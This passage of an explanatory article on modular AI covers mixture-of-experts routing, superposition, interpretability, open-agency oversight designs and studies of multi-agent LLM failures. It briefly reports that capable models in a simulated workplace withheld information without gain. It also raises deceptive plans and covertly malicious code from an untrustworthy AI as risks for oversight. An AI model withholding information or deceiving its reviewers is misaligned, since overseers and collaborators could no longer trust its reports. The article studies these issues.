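# Modular architectures for customizable and interpretable AI systems

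## What a modular AI system is and what it is for

A modular AI system consists of parts that people can run, replace or remove with limited and predictable effect on the rest. Ordinary software has worked this way for decades. For example, an engineer can change the database behind a web shop without rewriting the checkout page. Most AI models are instead monolithic. Their developers train and release a single large network, so when one behavior turns out to be wrong, there is no separate part to take out and fix. Researchers who propose modular designs hope to make AI systems easier to understand and adapt to a particular job, and more responsive to the person using them.

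### How a language model computes

Most of this research concerns large language models, programs that generate text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The vocabulary of Solar Open 2, a language model with a strong focus on Korean, has 196,608 tokens according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). In general Korean text, each token covers 5.4 bytes on average, or roughly two written syllables.

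The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with fixed rules for multiplying and adding them. Training sets these numbers. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, checks how much probability the network gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical conversations. Neither procedure assigns a function to any parameter, so any division of labor in the finished network arose because it lowered the prediction error.

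Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out the arithmetic. The model first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Solar Open 2). This vector is the token's hidden state, and it works as a running total. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, each layer computes two updates and adds them on:

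$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(h_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how relevant the earlier tokens are, converts these scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of vectors derived from those tokens. For example, the hidden state for "it" can carry information about the noun "it" stands for. The feed-forward network (FFN) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a non-linear function that suppresses negative values, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each intermediate value is a neuron. A neuron's incoming weights act as a pattern to match, and its outgoing weights are the vector it adds to the hidden state when the match is strong. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden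 state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Every component only adds to the running total, so the final hidden state is a sum with one term per component. This doesn't make the components separable, because each one computes its term from the total so far, and deleting an early term changes the later ones too.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

The model described so far is dense: it uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) replaces the feed-forward network in many or all of its layers with several parallel ones, the experts, and runs only a few of them per token. A router picks which. In most published models the router is a single matrix that turns the hidden state into one score per expert, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) explains. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the usual formula for the layer's output:

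$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

Here $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, and the sum runs over the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The router weight $g_i(h)$ comes from applying the softmax function to those $k$ scores, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one.

Take a hidden state of just two numbers, $h = (0.50, 1.00)$, and four experts with router scores 0.2, 2.0, −1.0 and 1.0. With $k = 2$, the router keeps experts 2 and 4. Their weights are $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1}) = 0.73$ and $e^{1}/(e^{2}+e^{1}) = 0.27$. If expert 2 outputs (1, −2) and expert 4 outputs (3, 2), the layer outputs

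$$0.73 \times (1, -2) + 0.27 \times (3, 2) = (1.54, -0.92)$$

and the hidden state becomes (2.04, 0.08). Experts 1 and 3 never run.

Real layers are much larger. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 256 such experts, of which 8 process each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The model has 688 billion parameters and uses 33 billion per token, the same number as its predecessor, which had 192 routed experts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token, less than 4%, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Such counts do not translate directly into computation saved, as *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) cautions when comparing a dense model with an MoE of the same total size. Both have 1.01 billion parameters, of which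 the MoE uses 302 million per token.

Engineers adopted mixture-of-experts (MoE) models to save computation. They did not design the boundaries between experts to help people understand the model. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls MoEs the dominant choice for scaling language models and treats their interpretability as an open question. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons most important to one subject, such as medicine or mathematics, sit in experts that also serve other subjects, so an expert is not necessarily a module.

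### Why dense networks are hard to read

Developers can inspect every number in a large language model, but nobody really knows how these models work internally, according to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Much of the difficulty is that the single neuron, the obvious unit to study, often has no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an earlier count by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 recognizable patterns per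 neuron in another small language model.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this is Korean" or "this word is a verb", and the network represents it as a direction in the space of its vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks, including a model trained to pass five features through two dimensions. When features were present most of the time, the model represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the model represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

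Superposition makes features interfere with one another. In a regular pentagon, neighboring feature directions are 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading along either neighbor's direction gives a false signal of 0.31, and reading along the other two gives −0.81, which the non-linear function sets to zero. The network can tolerate this error. But if the first and third features are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.19, while the second, which is absent, reads 0.62. Superposition is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example that text about the Eiffel Tower seldom involves quantum physics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, infers that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition and that frequent or safety-critical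 ones may need directions with less interference.

Large models have room for superposition and need it, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and a model must represent a great deal in few dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that the vocabulary alone puts over fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. Solar Open 2 has 48 tokens for every dimension of its hidden state, before counting any more abstract concepts. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy models to real networks.

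A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. In a small example from Bricken and colleagues, four features occur equally often, never together, and each determines the next token. The model has one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the model predicts that case perfectly and gives three tokens equal probability otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two features, the model always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron that responds to two features. From this and from failed attempts to train monosemantic models, Bricken and colleagues concluded in 2023 that changes of architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic. Herbst and colleagues do report a partial improvement, with neurons inside experts less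 polysemantic in their tests than those of dense models.

### Explaining a model afterwards, or building it to be readable

There are two broad responses to an unreadable network. Post-hoc interpretability explains a model that was trained without regard to explanation. Built-in interpretability trains the model so that the parts people read are parts it uses to compute its output. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by causal necessity, which requires the readable components to lie on the path of computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output.

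Suppose a model sorts patients by urgency. A researcher could train a second, small classifier to detect "suspected pneumonia" in the model's hidden states. This gives a post-hoc explanation, and overwriting the classifier's answer doesn't change the urgency rating because the rating never depended on it. A model with a concept layer must first compute a value for "suspected pneumonia" and then compute the rating from that value and others like it, so overwriting the value changes the rating. A concept layer is one of several ways to build readability into a model.

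Gao and colleagues object to post-hoc methods mainly because they can misrepresent what the model does. A classifier like the one just described can find information that the model never uses. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's activity as a longer list of cleaner features, reproduces that activity only approximately. Intervening on the model's own components and watching the output is more faithful, but it produces many small findings that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

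The criterion is sound, but being on the path of computation excludes little by itself, since every neuron of a dense model is on that path too. The criterion therefore depends on what counts as "readable", and the survey acknowledges that the field has no accepted way to measure this. Some designs also let information bypass the readable part to preserve accuracy. Gao and colleagues count these as built-in, with partial loss of fidelity. Someone could read the named concepts in such a model correctly and still miss what determined its decision.

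### What counts as a module

The idea that a complex system is easier to understand in parts is much older than language models. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, made it precise as near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

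Simon's example is a well-insulated building. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room insulate badly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles at its own temperature within a few hours, but the rooms still differ. After some days the whole building is at one temperature. Once the rooms have settled, one temperature reading per room is enough to describe the building. In a table of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, the large numbers form one block per room, and the numbers outside the blocks are close to zero.

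Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems have such a table, but argued that those that do are common in nature because complex things assemble faster from stable pieces. In his parable, two watchmakers each build watches of 1,000 parts. One builds in sub-assemblies of ten, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred at each part, the second takes about 4,000 times as long. But ordinary training adjusts all the parameters together, and no half-built piece has to be stable by itself, so Simon's argument gives no reason to expect a trained network to divide into parts on its own.

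*Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post, raises non-linearity as a further difficulty. Heat flow is linear, so a weak link has a weak effect, but in a non-linear system a small push can have a large effect. For example, if two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the hidden state can make the router swap one for the other.

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the software engineer David Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program makes an alphabetical index from every rotation of every line of a text. The first division followed the steps of processing: input, rotation, sorting, and output. The second gave each module one design decision to hide from the others, such as how the program stores lines in memory. Both versions work, but if a programmer later decides not to hold all the lines in memory at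 once, the first version needs changes in every module and the second in only one. Parnas called the principle behind the second division information hiding. A module's interface is what it reveals to other modules, and a good interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works.

Parnas also noted that the two versions might be identical once assembled into machine code. The modules existed in the source code that programmers read and edit. A trained network has only the weights that run, with no source code in which the decisions are still separate.

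Together, the two accounts suggest three tests for any part of an AI system. The first is whether someone can describe the part well enough to predict what it will do on new inputs. The second is whether someone can change it without changing behavior elsewhere. The third is whether someone can remove it so that its own function disappears and the rest still works. A part can pass each test to a greater or lesser degree, as one would expect if the interactions between parts are, in Simon's words, "weak but not negligible."

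A part can have a perfectly sharp boundary and still be a poor module, because removing it can change how much the other parts contribute. Deleting expert 2 from the worked example above makes the router select experts 4 and 1, with weights 0.69 and 0.31. Expert 4's weight is then two and a half times what it was, although expert 4 itself is unchanged. If expert 1 outputs (−1, 0), the layer's output moves from (1.54, −0.92) to (1.76, 1.38).

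### What modules are for

Parnas expected modules to make a program comprehensible and flexible, and to let separate teams build it faster. The first two benefits correspond to two aims of modular AI, which are to make a system comprehensible and to let people customize it for a particular job or organization. The third aim, user-level alignment, has no counterpart in Parnas's paper and means making a system act on the values and instructions of the person using it, within limits set by others.

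These aims are easy to confuse, and a design can meet one while missing the rest. Suppose a clinic wants an assistant that answers patients' questions between appointments and advises them whether to come in. One supplier offers a model that bases its advice on named findings, such as "fever for three days", so a doctor can see which finding was decisive. But the supplier has fixed the list and doesn't let customers change the model. The clinic cannot add its own referral rules, and a patient who badly wants to stay out of the hospital cannot have the model consider that preference.

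A different supplier lets the clinic use its own guidelines to train a small add-on. The assistant then follows local practice, though no one can say what the added weights do. Customization serves whoever does it, so if the clinic also trained the add-on to favor its paid services, the assistant would suit the clinic better but the patient worse.

A third assistant is a single model with no modules. It asks patients what matters to them and respects their answers within the clinic's safety rules, and it may serve patients best. Modularity could still help by storing each patient's preferences separately, for example in a written record that the patient can read and correct.

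### Where a system can be divided

The coarsest way to divide an AI system is into separate programs. The clinic could use one program to look up guidelines, a language model to draft the reply, and a conventional program to check doses against a table. The programs exchange text, code or numbers, which people can log and inspect, and the clinic can correct the dose table without retraining anything. Eric Drexler's open agency model extends this approach to very capable AI. Each language model in a system divided this way may still be monolithic.

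Designers can also divide the network itself, either into experts or around a concept layer. Experts in successive layers pass information through the hidden state, a vector of thousands of numbers that is hard to interpret because of superposition. The experts are also trained together, so each comes to depend on undocumented details of how the other behaves.

The remaining option is to add an adapter, a small set of weights that changes a model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. Detaching the adapter restores the earlier model exactly, as long as no one has merged it into the original weights. However, the added weights are no easier to describe than the original ones, and their effect depends on the network they are attached to.

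## Systems built from separate components

Much of the early writing on AI risk described a highly capable AI as a single agent that makes and carries out its own plans. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler of Oxford University proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Because one of these tasks is to develop new services, the collection can eventually cover every task that a single general agent could, without any part of it needing long-term goals of its own.

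### The open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler later described how systems of this kind could handle a large project such as building a factory or developing a drug. People write the goal as a prompt. Several generative models respond with different plans, and other models criticize these, for example by checking the cost estimates or looking for safety problems. People then choose a plan using these criticisms, or leave routine choices to automatic evaluators. Separate agents carry out the plan in small steps, each within a budget and a schedule. Independent monitoring systems report what happened, and people revise the plan accordingly.

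The case for safety depends largely on the interfaces between components. In an open agency, a plan must take a form that other components can act on, and people can usually read that form too, whereas a single agent could keep its plan hidden. Reviewers can reject a plan that is poorly explained. A flawed model also does less damage when critics see its proposals before other agents act on them, and when those agents have limited money and time.

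Drexler's model defines roles but doesn't specify which systems fill them. He notes that large, arbitrarily capable models could perform any or all of the roles. A company could therefore run an "open agency" in which one language model writes the plans, criticizes them and monitors the results. The critic would tend to miss the same mistakes as the planner. Drexler asks for diversity at every stage but doesn't say how much is enough.

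Choosing among finished plans also gives people limited control. A commenter on Drexler's essay noted that picking one plan out of $N$ conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits about what the chooser wants. That is 1.6 bits for three plans. Even choosing among four billion plans would convey only 32 bits, or 4 bytes, while a serious plan runs to thousands of bytes. The commenter suggested instead having people compare two drafts and the model revise its work after each comparison, so that every round adds another bit.

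*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by davidad, proposes a related but much stricter design that separates learning a model of the world, asking people what they want, planning, and acting. People would have to understand the world model as well as they understand existing science. Before anyone deployed a plan, a program would have to prove limits on what the plan could do in that world model. In March 2024 davidad marked the draft as largely outdated and pointed readers to Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the British agency ARIA. Neither the draft nor Drexler's essay reports an implementation, though Drexler observes that people already use AI this way for small tasks such as travel planning, where the bounded task is making the reservations.

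### Cognitive software, constructability and CCACS

The London company Conjecture tried to put similar ideas into practice. In February 2023 it announced cognitive emulation, which aimed to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (artificial general intelligences), in the words of a summary that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Such a system would solve problems the way a person does, so that people could follow its reasoning and know its limits.

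Conjecture's roadmap for 2025 and beyond, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, makes cognitive emulation the last of five phases. The earlier phases develop "cognitive software", programs for work that someone could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but that conventional code cannot do. In these programs, code fixes the order of the steps and calls a language model where a step needs one.

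One inspiration was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short JavaScript programs. Voyager saves these programs as skills that later programs can call, so it learns by accumulating code, without changing GPT-4's weights. People can review the code before it runs, pause it while it runs, or study the log afterwards.

Conjecture built two pieces of this plan: tactics.dev, a platform for running small programs that call language models, and CTAC, a programming language the company described as an early proof of concept. The roadmap gives no test results for either. A later phase called for language models that learn patterns without facts, so that developers could add facts one by one and watch how the models generalized from them. Conjecture found this too expensive to try. In March 2026, its co-founder Connor Leahy announced that the Conjecture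 project was ending.

Constructability, a 2024 proposal from the French AI safety center CeSIA, aims to replace most of the neural network with plain code. A language model would write the new AI system one feature at a time, and people would review each change as programmers review one another's work. Its proponents tested a small hybrid version on photographs of flowers, mostly daisies. They trained small networks to recognize petals and the central disk, combined these into a detector for flower heads, and used that to build a detector for the whole class of images.

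On a balanced set of images with and without the flower, the system was right 76% of the time. A single ordinary network, about as large as one of the system's small networks, reached 92%, so the system made three times as many errors. That is a large loss of accuracy in exchange for a readable structure, although a test on one class of images is weak evidence of how far the method could go. The researchers had also hoped that an AI model would sort the image segments into petals, disks and so on, but the models they tried were too unreliable, so they sorted the segments by hand.

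Ihor Ivliev's Comprehensible Configurable Adaptive Cognitive Structure (CCACS) is a proposal that has not been built. Its core reasons by formal, fully transparent rules. Opaque AI tools around the core look for patterns, a layer in between validates their findings, and a supervising layer handles strategy, ethics and emergencies. Most of the difficulty is in the validating layer, which has to check a tool's output without information about how the tool produced it. A further sketch, the Adaptive Composable Cognitive Core Unit (ACCCU), joins four CCACSs, each with its own specialty. Ivliev later called the detailed version of CCACS "naive/amateur" and moved on to other work.

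### A loan decision in four parts

Suppose a bank divides each loan decision among four components. A program retrieves the applicant's data, a neural network estimates the chance of default, a language model writes the explanation, and a loan officer approves or declines. For one applicant, the network estimates a 12% chance of default, above the bank's limit of 10%.

| Component | What it passes on | What a reviewer can check | What stays hidden |
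|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | A record of income, debts, missed payments and time in the current job | Whether each entry matches its source | Documents that the search missed |
| Scoring | "12%" | Whether the number moves when an entry changes | How the network combines the entries |
| Explanation | A letter to the applicant | Whether the facts in the letter appear in the record | Whether those facts affected the score |
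| Approval | "Declined" | Whether the decision follows the bank's limit | How carefully the officer looked at the case |

The record shows one missed payment and 14 months in the current job. The language model receives the record and the score, but nothing from inside the scoring network, and it writes in its letter that the bank declined because of the missed payment. To check this, a reviewer deletes the missed payment from the record and runs the scoring network again. The estimate falls only to 11.8%, which is still too high. The reviewer then restores the missed payment and changes 14 months to 24, and the estimate drops to 8%. The letter therefore left out the factor that made the difference, which was the short time in the job.

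The test is easy because the record and the score are separate and people can read both. If a single model read the applicant's documents and wrote the letter, the reviewer could still edit the documents and compare letters, but couldn't tell whether a changed outcome came from how the model read the documents or from how it assessed the risk. However, separating the components does not show how the scoring network works internally. The reviewer learns only the effects of the changes that somebody tried.

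Some faults come from mismatched assumptions between components. Suppose the retrieval program enters zero missed payments for people with no credit history, which is literally true, but the scoring network was trained on long-standing customers, for whom a zero meant years of punctual payment. Both components work as documented and every record looks normal, yet the bank lends too freely to people it knows nothing about. Parnas's information hiding is a drawback here because the interface conceals the one assumption the reviewer needs to know.

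### Whether readable parts make a readable system

Roman Leventov made the general point in a comment on Drexler's essay that a system with many components is still a system, and its properties can differ from those of its parts. For example, corporations full of good people can do harm, and herders who each act sensibly can ruin a common pasture. Leventov also doubted that an agency's goals are easier to change than a single agent's, since corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all consist of many parts and are notoriously hard to redirect.

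According to the comment, developers can give a single agent a budget and a deadline too, so these aren't advantages of the agency. A further point is that a written plan may be deceptive whichever system wrote it, so people would still have to examine the model's internal activity while it was writing. They would then have to interpret the whole system as well as each component.

Dividing a system can still help, as in the loan example, where it let a reviewer catch a false explanation. But Leventov demands that anyone who calls a particular design more readable show it for that design, and Voyager shows why this is needed. Among the skills from one run, Conjecture found sensible ones such as "craftChest.js" next to "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe.js" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js". Anyone who knows JavaScript can read each of these programs, but it is much harder to work out which of several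 overlapping programs the system will call next, and this gets harder as the library grows.

Readable code can also be written to mislead. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code. Constructability would face the same problem if the AI writing the code were untrustworthy, because the safety of this approach depends on reviewers noticing what is wrong.

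### How systems of several language models fail

Leventov argued by analogy, but there are now measurements from multi-agent systems. In these systems, several language models take different roles, such as programmer and tester, and work on a task by sending each other messages. The messages are mostly ordinary text, so people can read them.

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had people read the logs of such systems and label what went wrong. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the study covered seven popular systems and more than 200 tasks, and often found only minimal gains over a single agent. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They distinguished 14 kinds of failure in three groups, for which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares:

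- Faults in the specification, such as ambiguous roles or no rule for when to stop, made up 42% of failures.
- Breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information that one agent never passed on, made up 37%.
- Poor checking of the result made up 21%.

These numbers are shares of the failures, so they do not measure how often the systems fail. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that the dataset has since grown to 1,642 logs.

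Cemri and colleagues did not expect better language models alone to solve the problem. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare these systems to organizations of capable people that fail because of a flawed structure. An early version of the study, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarizes, tried clearer role definitions and other ways of organizing the agents, but neither was enough. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an engineer who knows a system's design still cannot tell which of the 14 failures it is most likely to show. This is close to what Leventov predicted, since someone can read the system's whole plan and still not know how it will behave.

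A strict output format makes an interface easier to check, but it gives the model another way to fail. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system that starts by having a language model list the agents to recruit in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, format errors that kept the system from producing an answer made up 53% of all errors on MMLU-Pro and 57% on MATH. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, but they saw similar errors in two other systems.

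*Silo-Bench* (2026) isolates the cost of coordination. Its designers split the information for a task among $k$ agents and compare their success rate with that of a single agent that has all of it:

$$\text{coordination cost} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate of } k \text{ agents}}{\text{success rate of one agent}}$$

In the experiments, pairs of agents lost between 15% and 49% of the single agent's performance. For example, if one agent solves 80% of the tasks and a pair solves 60%, the loss is 25%. Groups of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the two harder levels of task. The agents often collected nearly all the information they needed but failed to combine it into a correct answer. The comparison favors the single agent because it has nothing to communicate, but an organization that must keep its data in separate places can't use a single agent.

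Agents can also fail to share what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested eight models in a simulated workplace where agents lose nothing by helping a colleague and every agent is instructed to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out whether the models were unable or unwilling to cooperate, they automated one side of the communication at a time. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Someone reading the messages would have trouble noticing this, because a log contains only what the agents sent.

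*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports more hopeful results. It paired models on problems that each could solve alone and traced many failures to the conversation, such as when an agent didn't ask its partner for a missing fact. A simple fix helped with failures of this kind. These results may differ from those of Cemri and colleagues because two models working on one problem are easier to organize than a simulated software company. It is also hard to know which faults in a log matter. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies faults only in runs that ended with a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often the same faults occur in runs that end well.

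Even when agents cooperate, dividing the work may not be worthwhile. *ToMAS* concludes from earlier comparisons that simpler systems generally perform better at equal cost. Asking a single model the same question many times and keeping the best answer is one strong alternative. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and documents often matched or beat teams, and cost much less. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. Agents have to compress their reasoning into short messages, and the loss of information compounds from one layer of the organization to the next. If each message kept 90% of the relevant information, 59% would remain after five handovers.

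### The bitter lesson, and the replies to it

The results above fit an older argument that general systems that learn eventually outperform systems whose structure people designed. Its best-known version is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge of the problem into their programs, which helped in the short run. But general methods that could use more computing power, above all search and learning, later outperformed those programs by a wide margin.

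In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen made a related case against systems that only give advice. An AI that can act without waiting for human approval has an advantage wherever speed matters. It can also choose which data to collect and how to use its computing time, which makes it better at learning. Competition would therefore push companies to remove the human step.

Proponents of constructability answer that Sutton's lesson favors computing power and search, and that neither requires deep learning. They point to the chess program Stockfish, whose rating rose by 780 points between versions 1 and 10 while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines. However, Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, so it is now an example for Sutton's side too.

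Sutton's argument applies less to the open agency model. He objected to building in human knowledge of a problem, and a rule that the planner may not approve its own plan contains no such knowledge. A better model can take over the same role. Gwern's argument does apply, because every review takes time and money. A commenter on Drexler's essay guessed that enough independent checks would require 10 to 20 times the computing hardware, and expected people to pay for this only where they are accountable for the harm a system causes.

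Drexler concedes that single agents may be efficient for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving. For large projects, he argues that merging planning, decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque process would undermine accountability, because nobody could check these functions against each other. Conjecture gives the hypothetical example of a line of code that lowers the popularity of users from an ethnic minority. A court could identify the line, its author and the managers responsible, and could clear everybody else. If a neural network had learned to do the same thing, the company could blame the algorithm.

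The other reply is fault tolerance, which is easier to quantify. Suppose three components each check a loan record, each is wrong in 10% of cases, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of cases. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes redundancy and consensus of this kind as a route to reliable systems. But if the three components are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 10%. Letting them discuss the case first can make it worse, since agents in a debate sometimes give up a correct minority view under pressure to agree. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes probably overlap too, and a bank would have to measure that overlap before it could count on anything near 2.8%.

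## Whether experts and sparse connections make a network readable

Each language model in the systems described above can be a single undivided network, but developers can also divide the network itself. A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its experts on each token, and a weight-sparse model has only a few connections between its neurons. Both designs leave less to examine behind any one prediction, but people may still be unable to understand what remains. The evidence on whether a model's experts are interpretable seems at first to conflict.

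### Probing neurons for a single concept

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept, such as "this token is a verb", from a network's internal activity. A k-sparse probe uses only k neurons. To build one, researchers collect tokens with and without the concept, compare each neuron's average activity on the two groups, and keep the k neurons with the largest difference. They then fit a simple classifier to those neurons. If the probe works with k = 1, a single neuron carries the concept, but if it needs dozens, the concept is spread across them.

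Herbst and colleagues applied this method to 12 models and 58 concepts from grammar, computer code, ordinary text and LaTeX. They trained probes using 1 to 64 neurons on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoEs, then compared the best probe from each. Probes on the best experts often scored almost as well with one neuron as with many, while single-neuron probes on dense models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion. Neurons matched single concepts more closely in models with sparser routing. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%.

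The comparison favors experts in two ways. An MoE offers many more candidates for the best probe, since each layer contains several experts. The probes for an expert also saw only tokens that the router had sent there, so the router had already done some of the sorting. This can inflate the score, which is an F1 score, a combination of precision (how many "yes" answers are right) and recall (how many true cases the probe finds). If a share $p$ of the cases is true, a probe that always answers "yes" scores

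$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

or 0.67 when half the cases are true and 0.95 when 90% are. An expert that receives mostly verbs could therefore do well on "verb" without any verb neuron, unless the researchers rebalanced its sample. A high score also doesn't prove that the neuron responds to nothing else.

### Giving each expert a label

Herbst and colleagues then analyzed whole experts instead of individual neurons. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it changed the hidden state most, and the tokens this change made more likely. A language model summarized these in a one-sentence label. A second language model used the label to distinguish ten new passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were active. In the three models they labeled, most experts reached an F1 score above 0.8.

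The labels describe narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and another helps complete chemical names such as "glutamine". One Qwen3 expert responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts perform fine-grained tasks, and that earlier researchers were wrong to look for specialists in broad subjects or in single tokens.

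To support this, they sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the tokens each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Merging clusters hides differences, so some increase is almost unavoidable, and only the size of the increase counts as evidence.

They also tested 30 OLMoE experts on sentences written to fit their labels. For example, an expert that completes idioms should act at the second "the" in "the elephant in the room" and make "room" more likely. The tested expert was usually among the eight largest contributors in its layer. Because OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token, this shows that the router reliably selects an expert when its label applies, but little more. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the tested expert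 out 80% of the time, compared with the 87.5% expected from random selection.

### Routing follows the hidden state

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the router's arithmetic. If $P$ is the router's matrix, the scores for a hidden state $h$ are $Ph$, and for any two tokens $i$ and $j$,

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$$

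where $\lVert P \rVert$ is the most that the router can stretch any vector. Tokens with nearly equal hidden states therefore get nearly equal scores and tend to go to the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version of this bound, and measurements on five models agree with it. The reverse does not hold. The router compresses thousands of numbers into one score per expert, so tokens with very different hidden states can also go to the same experts. On this account, specialization comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, and explaining what an expert does is at least as hard as explaining those.

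They then examined whether you can tell what a text is about from the experts it uses. They ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three MoEs. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the tokens. The overlap between two solutions is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. For example, two lists of eight experts that share six have an overlap of 6/10, or 60%.

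When different models solved the same problem, the experts used for their solutions overlapped by about 60%, no more than for one model's solutions to different problems. The overlap was much higher for two solutions by one model to the same problem. Expert use therefore depends at least as much on which model wrote the solution as on the problem. This doesn't rule out narrow experts like the one that closes brackets, since solutions to any problem contain formulas. Wang and colleagues also found that mathematical texts and general web texts tend to be routed to different experts, so routing does reflect broad differences between kinds of text.

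The experts a model uses to process a prompt are also a poor guide to the ones it uses to generate an answer. When the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b processed an exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon, its late layers used nearly the same experts for both texts. The researchers then removed 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers. The model's loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on generated answers, so a test on prompts alone would have wrongly suggested that the model could do without those experts.

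### Several unrelated topics in one expert

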